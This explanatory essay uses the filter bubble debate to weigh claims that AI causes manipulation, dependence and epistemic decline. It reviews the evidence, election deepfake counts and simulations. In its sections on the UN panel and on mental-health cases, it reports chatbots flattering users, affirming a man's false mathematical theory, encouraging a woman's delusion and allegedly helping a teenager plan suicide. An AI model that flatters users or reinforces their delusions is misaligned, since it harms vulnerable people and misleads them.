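# What the filter bubble controversy teaches about judging claims that AI harms society

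## The filter bubble claim and the AI claims that resemble it

A filter bubble is the narrowed range of information that a person supposedly receives because an algorithm tailors it to them. Eli Pariser, an American internet activist, popularised the term in 2011, when search engines and social networks had begun to adjust what they showed each user. He feared that people would come to see very different information without noticing, and that public life would suffer. Journalists and politicians took up the idea well before researchers had measured much of it. Fifteen years of research have since supported some parts of the claim, contradicted others and left some open. In 2026 scientists and officials are making similar claims about artificial intelligence, saying that chatbots manipulate people, make them dependent and weaken a society's ability to tell what is true. The filter bubble is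 a useful precedent because researchers have studied it with almost every available method.

### How a feed or a search engine chooses

A feed is the list of posts people see when they open an app such as Facebook or TikTok. It holds more than most people will read, so the order matters. Instagram reported that its users in 2016 saw 30 per cent of the posts in their feeds. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, describes how platforms produce that order. Software first cuts the available posts to a few hundred candidates. A statistical model then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each one, by liking it, commenting on it, sharing it or watching it through. The software puts the posts with the highest estimates at the top, after adjustments such as one that keeps a single poster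 from filling the screen.

In Facebook's 2018 version, engineers gave each kind of interaction a weight, and a model estimated the probability of each. The formula multiplied each probability by its weight, added up the results, and adjusted the total for how close the user was to the poster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a comment counts ten times as much as a like. A post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a comment scores 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, while a post with a 25 per cent chance of a like and no chance of a comment scores 0.25. A post that provokes replies can therefore outrank one that more people enjoy.

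The model estimates these probabilities mostly from how users with similar histories engaged with similar posts, so a person who watches sailing videos gets more of them. This is why people suspect that recommendations narrow what users see. But the same systems also recommend unfamiliar material, partly to test whether the user likes it, and they are poor at predicting what users will engage with. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, people engage with fewer than 1 per cent of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5 per cent on TikTok.

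A search engine has less room to personalise because the query limits what it can sensibly return, but it can still reorder the results. In December 2009 Google extended personalised search to people who had not signed in, using up to 180 days of searches and clicks linked to a cookie, a small file in the user's browser. Users who disliked this had to opt out, as eWeek reported in *Google Opens Personalized Results to All*.

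### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

Early accounts of personalised news were hopeful. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, a technologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, imagined a newspaper called The Daily Me, which would mix headlines with items about the reader's acquaintances and travel plans. In a passage that Elon University has collected, he supposed that a reader might pay more for ten well-chosen pages than for a hundred. The reader could turn personalisation up or down with a knob. Another excerpt, in Elon University's *Less Is More*, describes software that reads every news wire and prints a paper "in an edition of one".

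Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, saw the same invention as a warning. In *Republic.com* (2001), he asked whether a world of Daily Mes would be good for democracy. *Democracy and the Internet* (2001), an essay by Sunstein, argues that a free society needs people to come across material they would not have chosen, and needs most citizens to have some experiences in common. Newspapers and evening news programmes supplied both, however imperfectly. A reader looking for the football results might stop at a story about Germany. Someone who filters everything in advance loses those encounters.

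Sunstein added a psychological mechanism, group polarisation. When like-minded people discuss a question, they tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they began with. One explanation is that such a group produces many arguments for its own side and few against. The other is that members move towards the dominant opinion because they want the others to think well of them. Sunstein expected the shift towards extremes to be larger where people think of themselves as sharing an identity.

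In all this the reader does the filtering. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Pariser argued that companies were doing it, and treated Google's change of December 2009 as a sign of a general shift. An extract from the book, which Outlook Business published as *Cause for Concern*, names three features that Pariser thought were new. Each person is alone in the bubble, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers. The bubble is invisible, since Google does not tell users who it thinks they are. And people do not choose to enter it the way they choose a partisan television station. Pariser had reason to think the matter urgent, because 36 per cent of Americans under thirty already got news through social networking sites, and a senior Facebook executive expected uncustomised websites to look quaint within three to five years.

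Attributing the filtering to companies rather than readers made the claim more alarming, but it also left the claim with less supporting evidence. Group polarisation happens among people who talk to one another. A person alone in a bubble has no group to impress and no fellow members supplying arguments, so experiments on group discussion lend little direct support to Pariser's version. His version needs separate evidence that people change when they see tailored information on their own.

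### How the claim spread, and what it came to mean

By the end of the decade the filter bubble had become a stock explanation for political shocks, though the media scholar Axel Bruns considers the evidence for it scant. His *Filter bubble* (2019) recounts how commentators treated filter bubbles as crucial in enabling Britain's vote to leave the European Union and the elections of Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro, and blamed search and social media companies for letting the bubbles form. They reasoned that personalised feeds had shown voters only what suited their existing views, which had hardened as a result. The explanation was appealing because it accounted for both the results and the surprise of people who had not expected them.

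The meaning of "filter bubble" shifted over time. Pariser's founding example, in 2011, was a difference between two friends' Google results for "BP" after an oil spill. Later discussion turned to social media, and in 2015 Pariser argued that Facebook's algorithm would tend to amplify news that a user's political allies favoured. A finding that Google's results were nearly identical for everybody would have refuted the 2011 claim but not the 2015 one. In his 2017 farewell speech, Barack Obama warned that it had become safer for many people to "retreat into our own bubbles", which describes a choice people make rather than the effect of an algorithm.

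That is closer to an echo chamber, where people mostly meet views they already share, whether by their own choice, through their contacts or because of an algorithm. Sunstein warned of echo chambers by name in a later edition, *Republic.com 2.0* (2007), and spoke of an obligation to leave them at least some of the time in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Wordwatch Echo Chamber*. Many writers use "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" interchangeably, while Bruns defines both differently, by patterns of connection and communication among users.

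Filter bubbles and echo chambers can occur separately. If a search engine shows one person investment news about an oil company and another person news of its oil spill, the first may be in a filter bubble, though nobody has shielded that person from an opposing opinion. Someone who follows only fellow partisans and reads their posts in chronological order is in an echo chamber that no ranking algorithm created. A feed that learns a user's politics and then hides opposing views would create both. The distinction matters because changing an algorithm can undo only the isolation that the algorithm caused.

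### The five links

To say that a technology harms society through its effect on people is to say five things, and each could be true while the next is false. Call them the five links:

1. The system has the tendency.
2. People meet it in ordinary use.
3. The system, and not their own choice, is responsible.
4. It changes them.
5. The changes add up to social harm.

A formula that rewards predicted engagement gives some reason to expect a tendency toward the narrow feeds described in the filter bubble claim. That tendency doesn't establish that ordinary users get a narrow feed. A person who follows relatives, a football club and two newspapers gives the model mixed material, and the platform's own adjustments for variety help limit repetition. Settling the question requires measuring ordinary users' exposure, meaning what they actually receive.

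Even if users' feeds do turn out narrow, the users may be largely responsible, because the algorithm learned from what they clicked. Narayanan thinks that rabbit holes on YouTube emerge from the interaction between the algorithm and its users, and he objects to attributing them to only one or the other. That is plausible, but research can still measure how much narrower a feed is than it would have been under a different ranking.

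Even a narrow feed may not change anyone's opinions. Partisans who read agreeable news might have held the same opinions anyway, and people skim, forget and hear other views at work. Changes in individuals also do not translate directly into changes in society. Small shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, while shifts too small to notice in any one person can decide a close election. A harm can also lie in what citizens share rather than in changes to individuals. Sunstein worries about the loss of common experience, which a survey of each citizen's opinions could miss.

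The uncertainty about each link also compounds. A reader who gives each of the five links an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the whole claim about a 33 per cent chance (0.8 to the fifth power). Even certainty about one link would raise that figure only to about 41 per cent. Evidence that the final harm occurred doesn't establish the earlier links either, because a country may grow more divided for reasons unrelated to feeds.

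### What it takes to show an effect

The hardest of these questions are about cause. Suppose a team wants to know whether a ranked feed makes people dislike their political opponents. Comparing people who use such feeds with people who do not would be misleading, because the two groups also differ in age, interest in politics and much else. The team needs the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the ranked feed or with a different version of it. Nobody can observe that for an individual, who either had the ranked feed or did not.

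Random assignment solves the problem for groups. The team lets chance decide which volunteers get the ranked feed and which get posts in chronological order. With enough volunteers, the two groups will be alike on average, even in traits nobody measured. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the feed is the likely cause.

In an invented example, 1,000 people get each feed. The outcome is affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the opposing political side, which researchers usually measure as the gap between a person's ratings of their own party and of the other. After three months, the average gap is one point larger in the ranked group. Whether one point is a lot depends on how much the gap varied between people to begin with, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. If the SD is 20 points, the effect is one twentieth of that, or 0.05 SD. Using SDs lets researchers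 compare the size of an effect on party ratings with one on loneliness or test scores, but it doesn't show how much either effect matters.

The one-point difference might also be due to chance in who was assigned to which group. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well; if the team repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true effect. Here the range is roughly −0.8 to +2.8 points. Because it includes zero, the team would report a null result, meaning that they detected no effect. This result counts against increases above about 2.8 points, or 0.14 SD, but does not rule out smaller ones, although people often take a null result as proof of no effect. If 10,000 people had received each feed, the range around the same one-point difference would have been about 0.4 to 1.6, and the team would have reported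 that the feed increases polarisation.

Randomized experiments can miss some social harms. Narayanan notes that American politicians became less civil on social media because uncivil posts drew more attention. That change affects everyone, including volunteers assigned a chronological feed. Comparing two groups in the same society can therefore miss spillovers, which are effects of one person's treatment on others.

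### Three claims about AI

The most authoritative recent statement of all three AI claims is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The UN General Assembly established the 40-expert panel in 2025, and the panel released these first findings on 1 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), some months after the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a separate expert assessment. Panel members serve in a personal capacity and say they broadly agree with the text, which does not represent the UN's position.

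The manipulation claim is that AI systems can change what people believe or do, by bypassing their judgement, for the benefit of whoever configures the system. The panel's case starts with how design can make a model more persuasive. Post-training, in which developers adjust a model after it has learned from large amounts of text, can make it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and prompting, meaning the instructions given to the finished model, can add another 27 per cent. Raters judged between 15 and 40 per cent of the claims from models optimised this way to be likely misinformation, yet false claims persuaded as well as true ones. In the laboratory, one such model moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. Small, freely available models can match the leading ones after further training. In its strongest form, the claim is that almost anyone could soon hold millions of persuasive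 private conversations without needing to tell the truth.

These results show what a model can do and how it affects people who take part in a test, but not how many citizens talk about politics with a model that someone has tuned to persuade them. The percentages for post-training and prompting are also relative, so a 51 per cent gain turns a two-point shift into about three points and a ten-point shift into about fifteen.

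Dependence is reliance on a chatbot that a person finds hard to reduce or that displaces human contact. The panel's argument starts with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. People prefer answers that agree with them, training on those preferences strengthens the tendency, and the flattery prolongs conversations and builds emotional attachment. The panel says that at least 24 per cent of American adults use chatbots for therapy and companionship, and that this use has far outpaced the evidence on safety. The strongest form of the claim is that companies are selling a product that deepens the need it appears to meet, and that the people buying it are poorly placed to notice.

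The evidence is strongest on ordinary use, although the 24 per cent figure measures use, not dependence. It is much less clear whether chatbots are responsible for their users' loneliness. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, in which case heavy users would be lonelier than others even if chatbots had no effect. The panel also accepts that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as well as human contact does, so the same conversations may both help and harm users.

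Epistemic decline is a claimed loss in people's ability to reason and judge, or in the range and reliability of what a society knows. The panel thinks cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool, can undermine an individual's critical thinking when it replaces effort. For societies, the panel describes three problems: people collectively become less able, over time, to tell truth from falsehood; a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake (the "liar's dividend"); and machine-written content can imitate wide public agreement ("synthetic consensus"). The panel holds that together these corrode the shared reality that democratic deliberation requires.

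That last sentence closely resembles Sunstein's claim about citizens with nothing in common and Pariser's about a centrifugal force, and the panel itself lists engagement-driven ranking among the causes. The panel also makes a familiar shift from describing a tendency to asserting a present harm. In the passage's heading, it writes that AI "can erode" the shared reality. A few lines below, it writes that AI-assisted disinformation "is undermining" a trustworthy information ecosystem, a claim that needs all five links.

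The table sets out what each claim has to establish.

| Link | Filter bubble | Manipulation | Dependence | Epistemic decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system has the tendency | Ranking by predicted engagement narrows what it shows | Models can write text that shifts beliefs, true or false | Chatbots flatter users and prolong conversations | Models do people's thinking for them and produce convincing fakes |
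| People meet it in ordinary use | Real users' feeds are narrow | People talk with models that someone has tuned to persuade | Many users cannot easily cut back | People routinely rely on AI answers or meet AI fakes |
| The system, not their own choice, is responsible | Feeds are narrower than users' own choices would make them | The model achieves more than an advert or a canvasser would | Design, not earlier loneliness, drives heavy use | Skills fall because of the tool, not because weaker reasoners favour it |
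| It changes them | Views harden or knowledge shrinks | New beliefs last and affect decisions | Human contact or well-being falls | People reason worse unaided or doubt genuine evidence |
| The changes add up to social harm | The public divides and lacks common facts | Elections or policies turn out differently | Isolation rises across the population | A society loses the means to settle factual disputes |

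### Where the comparison is weak

A chatbot writes its own answer, whereas a feed selects from what other people wrote. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026), a civil-society body, has a chapter on language models as "the new gatekeepers of information", but the term fits an editor or a feed better, since a gatekeeper only lets other people's work through. With a feed, researchers can compare the posts that were available with the ones that appeared. A chatbot has no such list of available answers, because it writes each one after the user types the question, and two people may get different answers simply because they asked differently. The counterfactual is also harder to define. For a ranked feed, it can be the same posts in chronological order. For a chatbot, it might be a search engine, a friend or no answer at all, and the measured effect will depend on which of these the researchers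 pick.

A chatbot can also meet an objection with a counter-argument and continue for an hour, which no ranked list of posts can do. Weak effects from feeds are therefore a poor guide to the effects of conversation. But users open a chatbot deliberately and set the subject, much as a query constrains a search engine. Of the three features that Pariser thought were new, solitude describes a private chat even better than it describes a feed. Invisibility applies too, since users cannot see how a company trained the model. Involuntary entry applies least, as long as the chatbot remains something that people choose to consult.

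Some of the feared effects of AI are even the opposite of a filter bubble. Pariser worried that everyone would see something different, whereas the UN panel warns that reliance on a few models, trained on overlapping data, could make knowledge and culture more uniform. Evidence that people's information is not splintering would count against a filter bubble but not against this growing uniformity.

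The two technologies are also merging. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that the feed code X published in January 2026 mixes posts from accounts the user follows with others that machine learning finds across the platform, and ranks them with a system adapted from Grok-1, a chatbot's language model. A feed of this kind still selects what other people wrote.

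## Personal stories and counts of incidents

The first public evidence for the filter bubble came from a few friends. In 2011, Pariser described two people's searches for "BP". One saw results about the environmental consequences of the oil spill, and the other saw stock tips. For a TED talk the same year, he asked friends to search for "Egypt", which was in the middle of an uprising, and send him screenshots. The blog post *Eli Pariser* describes two of them. Scott's results covered the protests and the attack on the journalist Lara Logan, while Daniel's first page had travel links and nothing about current politics.

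In Masaryk University's transcript of the talk, Pariser also offers an explanation, citing an engineer's remark that Google tailored results using 57 signals, including the user's computer, browser and location.

The screenshots show that two people could search for the same word and get very different results, but not how often that happened. Pariser asked "a bunch of friends" and presented results from two of them, and a speaker naturally picks a striking pair. The screenshots also don't show why the results differed. Nobody had one person run the search twice to see how much the results varied for the same user, and during an uprising the news changes by the hour. If location explained the difference, Google was tailoring its results to where Daniel was, not to his opinions.

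### The YouTube stories

Later press accounts were more alarming. In a 2018 column for *The New York Times*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube began offering her white supremacist material after she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies, and that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. The next year the paper published Kevin Roose's *The Making of a YouTube Radical*, about Caleb Cain, a young college dropout from West Virginia who had spent several years absorbed in far-right videos.

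Cain gave Roose his viewing history of more than 12,000 videos. This is much better evidence than a pair of screenshots because it shows what he watched and in what order. It still can't show what he would have watched if YouTube had recommended something else. Cain also left the far right through left-wing creators on YouTube, so any effect the recommendations had on him was not in only one direction.

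The larger difficulty is that reporters mostly hear from people who have a story to tell. Suppose that a million people watch the same videos and 100 of them become extremists. A reporter who interviews ten of the 100 will hear ten similar and sincere accounts, and would hear much the same if 100,000 had become extremists. People who watched a few of the videos and got bored have no story to tell, and nobody can work out a rate without counting them.

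### The deepfake forecasts for 2024

Counting incidents is better than collecting stories, provided researchers decide in advance what to count and where to look. The 2024 elections were a good opportunity to do this, because people had warned about AI beforehand and had said when the harm would occur.

More than 60 countries voted in 2024. The World Economic Forum ranked AI-generated misinformation and disinformation as the second most likely cause of a global crisis that year (Munich Security Conference, 2024). Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb that could change voters' preferences. The *Washington Post* said in an April 2024 headline that deepfakes threatened to upend elections worldwide and that no one could stop them (quoted in Calvet-Bademunt, *The AI Election Panic*, 2025). Some commentators even spoke of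 "tech-enabled Armageddon" (quoted in CNAS, *AI's impact on elections is being overblown*, 2024).

Most of these warnings used "could" or "threaten", so strictly speaking no result would have refuted them. But they led people to expect many effective deepfakes, and researchers could check whether those appeared.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found few viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in recent European elections. It confirmed 16 in the British general election of July 2024 and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). The institute had earlier found AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, TechInformed reported.

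In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the institute's researchers had found no conclusive evidence that AI fakes had a meaningful impact on election results. The IET's article opens with a stronger claim, that the fakes "did not meaningfully impact" the results. Stockwell gave two reasons to think the effect was small: AI produced little of the misleading material in circulation, and the people who consumed deepfakes often agreed with them already. Those reasons carry more weight than the lack of conclusive evidence, because nobody had a good way to measure the effect directly. The Munich Security Conference notes that results did not differ from the polls in any way that pointed to AI, but polls routinely miss by a few points, so that comparison could reveal only a large swing.

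In the best-known incident, an automated phone call in January 2024 used an AI clone of Joe Biden's voice to urge New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. The call reached up to 25,000 voters according to the Munich Security Conference, or up to 20,000 according to Calvet-Bademunt. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million. Nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the call. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message, and that it worked only on people who believed the president was phoning them personally.

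Their essay examines all 78 cases in a database that the magazine *WIRED* compiled from elections around the world. Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In one, a candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, which were deceptive, they estimated that similar content would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI. Cheap fakes, which are misleading edits made with ordinary tools, turned up seven times as often as AI content in another group's record of misinformation about the American election. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that producing fakes was never the main obstacle. A propagandist still has to reach people, and the people most willing to believe a fake are usually partisans who need no persuading. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* similarly argues that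 a fake has no effect until somebody sees it, and that attention is scarce.

Kapoor and Narayanan predicted before 2024 that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster, and on the available record they were right. They concede that the database's 78 entries are surprisingly few and that it may have many gaps. Another list, with an earlier starting date, had 133 entries.

A warning can also lead people to prevent the predicted harm. The Munich Security Conference partly credits new laws and technology companies' promises for the quiet year. Calvet-Bademunt disagrees, because the EU's AI Act was not yet in force and many American states had no relevant law. Calvet-Bademunt's view seems more plausible for legislation, but the companies' own restrictions may still have had an effect.

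### The 2026 midterms

Two years later AI content was no longer scarce. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted $137 million of spending on 220 AI-generated adverts by 11 October 2026. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the project's figure for the whole 2024 cycle was $50,000, and that the project thinks its 2026 figure is almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect. The makers were mostly campaigns and their allies, rather than anonymous accounts or foreign states. One advert showed a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan playing a board game with a "Death to America" card, a scene that never took place. Another showed a Tooth Fairy who could no longer afford to work in New York. The count therefore includes both plain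 fabrications and obvious jokes, and only some of the adverts carried a notice that AI had made them.

Campaigns spent money on the adverts because they expected them to work, but evidence that they did is harder to find. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) quotes a field report on the midterms by Harvard's Ash Center, which found "no standout stories of deepfakes significantly misleading a particular segment of voters" as of late October. The finding leaves out the last days of the campaign, when a fake would be hardest to correct. AI fakes did become common, two years later than forecast, but the prediction that they would sway voters still lacks support.

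### What a count of incidents misses

Many researchers reply that this is the wrong thing to count. A deepfake enters a database when somebody notices it, identifies it as AI and writes about it, and several of the feared harms would not be recorded this way.

People can cast doubt on genuine recordings by calling them deepfakes, an effect known as the liar's dividend. The Munich Security Conference describes an Indian candidate who dismissed a recording of himself criticising his own party as a deepfake, although independent fact-checkers found it authentic. After Biden withdrew from the presidential race, false claims circulated that his televised address was a deepfake. Stockwell adds that some British voters could no longer tell whether election material was real, and that deepfake pornography distressed female politicians and might deter other women from standing. He also reports that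 people abused a real candidate online because they thought his edited profile picture proved that he did not exist. Fear of AI contributed to that abuse, so exaggerated warnings can also cause harm.

Campaigns may also hide what they do. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) says that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign disparaged data-driven methods in public while relying heavily on digital advertising and the firm Cambridge Analytica. Outsiders learned of this only afterwards. Voters also now get election information from AI without any incident taking place. About two in five voters had received election details through an AI search summary, according to a survey by a political consultants' foundation that Xinhua cites. Far fewer go to a chatbot for election information, with 8 per cent of American adults doing so in a Pew Research Center survey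 cited in Bode and Groome's *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026).

The reply is a sound criticism of the method, because a list of viral deepfakes provides almost no information about private conversations with a persuasive chatbot, which the manipulation claim is mostly about. But the reply provides no evidence that the diffuse effects exist. Bode and Groome report that election officials worry AI content will erode public trust. That worry can be tested only if someone chooses a measure, such as the share of voters who reject genuine footage, and tracks it over time. Until then, people can claim that any election without visible harm was damaged in ways nobody could see.

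The counts weigh against large, public effects, because journalists and researchers in many countries were looking hard for a deepfake that had decided an election. The closest case was in Slovakia in 2023, where a fake recording of a liberal party leader discussing how to rig the vote appeared days before his party unexpectedly lost. Calvet-Bademunt lists other possible reasons for the loss, including pro-Russian sentiment and distrust of institutions. The timing alone can't show whether the recording changed the result, because we can't compare the election with the same one held without the recording.

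### Deaths and delusions after long conversations

The stories about chatbots and mental health are more serious, and some are far better documented. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of talking with an invented character on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother's lawsuit alleges that he withdrew from ordinary life as he grew attached to the character, and that it urged him to come home to it in their last exchange. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what caused his death.

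Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, his parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI answered in court that Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that it directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Each side selects from the same long record, and both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still do harm in other messages.

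Other cases involve delusions. In August 2025, *The New York Times* reported on Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness. Over three weeks, he spent about 300 hours talking with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He repeatedly asked the chatbot whether this was real, and it replied that it was. He stopped believing it after he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which answered that it was very unlikely to be true.

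Psychiatrists have also published cases. *You're Not Crazy* (Joseph Pierre and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who had never been psychotic but came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs show the chatbot encouraging the idea. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication. Three months later she was using chatbots intensively again, and the psychosis returned.

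### When a single case is strong evidence

Doctors have long had to judge whether a drug harmed a particular patient, and the same reasoning applies to chatbots. Harm that soon follows exposure is stronger evidence of a causal link, because there is less time for other causes to intervene. Timing is weaker evidence when someone talks with a chatbot every day, because anything that happens to them will happen soon after a conversation.

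A plausible mechanism strengthens the case further, especially when there is a record of it. Brooks's delusion concerned a theory that he and ChatGPT had developed together, and the transcript shows the chatbot vouching for it. The conversation therefore helps explain why he believed this particular theory, though he might have been vulnerable to some other false belief that month.

A relapse when use resumes is even stronger evidence. If a patient improves when the exposure stops and worsens when it resumes, that rules out causes that stayed the same throughout, such as genes or childhood. The woman in Pierre's report seems to fit this pattern, but before her relapse she had also stopped her antipsychotic and restarted a prescription stimulant, and either change could bring on psychosis in a susceptible person. Relapse on renewed use is one of the best kinds of case evidence, but it is unavailable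 for suicide, the gravest outcome.

A few cases are stronger evidence when the outcome is rare, because coincidence would produce fewer of them. Doctors recognised thalidomide's harm from a small number of births because the limb defects it caused were otherwise so unusual. In a chatbot case from 2025, physicians in Seattle treated a 60-year-old man for bromide poisoning, which is also now very rare, after he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He told them that he had consulted ChatGPT about giving up salt. They could conclude without a control group that the bromide made him ill, but the chatbot's part remains uncertain because they never saw his conversation.

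Suicide, by contrast, is common. OpenAI reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Kotran. At the World Health Organization's global rate of about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, roughly 100,000 of them would die by suicide annually even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and many would have used it shortly before. A large number of such deaths is therefore weak evidence by itself that chatbots cause suicide. In the Raine and Setzer cases, the evidence is what the chatbots wrote, which bears on those two deaths but not on whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate. Companies' figures on how many users show signs of distress don't answer that question either, since the distress, like loneliness, may have begun before the chatbot use.

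### Rare severe harm and small widespread harm

Suppose a chatbot triggers a psychotic episode in one user in 10,000. If 1,000 volunteers used it in a trial, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that none of them had an episode, and the researchers might reasonably report that the product seemed safe. Among 1.2 billion users, the same risk would mean 120,000 episodes. Trials may also screen out people with a history of psychosis, who are probably most at risk. Harm of this kind usually comes to light through case reports. Researchers can then estimate the risk by comparing past chatbot use among people admitted to hospital with a first psychotic episode and among similar people who stayed well.

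Suppose instead that the chatbot makes every user slightly lonelier, by 0.05 standard deviations. No patient would see a doctor about it, and no reporter could identify its effect on any one person, because everyone's loneliness varies far more than that from week to week. If a user blamed the chatbot for their loneliness, most of that loneliness would probably have other causes. Only a comparison of thousands of people, preferably randomised, could detect the change. Even if such a trial found that the average user benefits, the psychiatrists' case reports could still be correct.

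## Simulations and audits that test the system without its users

Case reports start with a person who came to harm and work backwards. Researchers can also start with the system and test it without the public. A simulation replaces both the platform and its users with a model, while an audit sends scripted accounts or prompts to the real platform. Both methods give researchers more control than any study of the public allows. For example, they can have four scripted accounts watch the same 60 videos in the same order.

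### A feedback loop in numbers

Imagine a feed with two topics, A and B. The user clicks on 60 per cent of the A posts and 40 per cent of the B posts. After each round, the software gives each topic the share of the feed that it had of the clicks. If A now fills a share s of the feed, its next share is

0.6s / (0.6s + 0.4(1 − s)).

If the feed starts evenly split (s = 0.5), A's next share is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60, followed by 0.69, and it reaches 0.98 after ten rounds. The ratio of A to B grows by half in every round, so A's share climbs towards 1. On an evenly split feed, this user would have given B 40 per cent of the clicks. The loop has therefore made the feed far narrower than the user's own choices, as the third link of the filter bubble claim requires.

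If the platform instead fills a fifth of the slots at random, with half of those going to each topic, the next share becomes 0.8 times the formula above, plus 0.1. A's share still rises from 0.5, but it settles near 0.76, so B never disappears.

In another version, there are no random posts, but the user gets tired of A. The click rate on A is still 60 per cent when A fills half the feed, but it falls by 8 percentage points for every 10 points that A's share gains. Once A fills 75 per cent of the feed, the user is equally likely to click on a post about either topic, and the shares stop changing. If the user had liked both topics equally from the start, the shares would never have changed.

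The same mechanism therefore produces an almost total bubble, a mild one or none, depending on what the modeller assumed about boredom and random posts. Very different assumptions can also lead to almost the same feed. Someone who found a real feed that was three-quarters A could not tell whether the platform's random posts or the user's boredom had kept the share of A from rising further. A model like this is useful mainly for working out what to measure.

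Mathematical models of epistemic decline depend on their assumptions in the same way. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) wrote equations for how people's reasoning about new problems and their store of knowledge change as machines become more capable. Depending on the coefficients, AI either improves both or causes both to decline, and if it sufficiently weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, the stable healthy level vanishes. This last result shows only that a collapse is mathematically possible. Jolakoski and colleagues call irreversible decline a modelling hypothesis, because nobody has yet followed users of generative AI for long enough to estimate the coefficients.

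### Simulated societies

Researchers can now use language models to simulate users who read and write. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a social network with 500 users, all simulated by GPT-4o-mini. Each user had a persona drawn from a large American election survey, with an age, a party, a religion and hobbies. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow somebody. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from strangers.

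In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, echo chambers formed without anyone programming them. They measured this with the E–I index, which is the number of ties between groups minus the number within groups, divided by the total. It runs from −1, when everybody follows only their own side, to +1. The simulated network averaged −0.84, so about 92 per cent of ties stayed within a political group. A tenth of the users held at least three-quarters of all followers, and strongly partisan users had slightly more followers than others.

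Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes, each in a stronger form than a commercial platform would be likely to accept.

| Change | Followers of the most-followed user | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Strangers' posts in chronological order | 56 | Echo chambers no weaker; partisan users gained influence |
| Less-reposted posts favoured | 132 | No measurable effect on echo chambers or partisan influence |
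| More posts from political opponents | 188 | Little change |
| Posts rated high for empathy and reasoning favoured | 168 | Index moved to −0.74; partisan users lost influence; attention slightly more concentrated overall |
| Follower and repost counts hidden | 190 | Users followed and reposted more |
| Biographies hidden | 192 | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm. Their results support this for echo chambers, which persisted when strangers' posts appeared in chronological order. But the results suggest the opposite for the concentration of attention. The basic platform filled half of every timeline with popular posts, and when it stopped doing so, the most-followed user lost almost three-quarters of their followers.

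It is less clear that the simulated users behave like people. A language model playing a Republican may choose whom to follow by politics more consistently than most Republicans do, since real users also follow relatives, comedians and football clubs. Larooij and Törnberg got the same patterns with two other language models, so the patterns probably don't come from a quirk of GPT-4o-mini, but they could come from a tendency that all three models share. The researchers describe their findings as a starting point for further research, which seems right.

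Researchers can test simulated users by running the same experiment on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a paper with a co-author at Meta, describes 13,835 simulated users who read real posts from X over 20 steps. The researchers tried three ways of getting them to engage with verified news: adding more of it, moving it up the feed and attaching celebrities to it. All three worked, and moving news up the feed worked best. The researchers compared the effect of adding more news with the result of a similar experiment on people, and the two effects were in the same direction. They made no such comparison for moving news up the feed, the result that matters most for the filter bubble.

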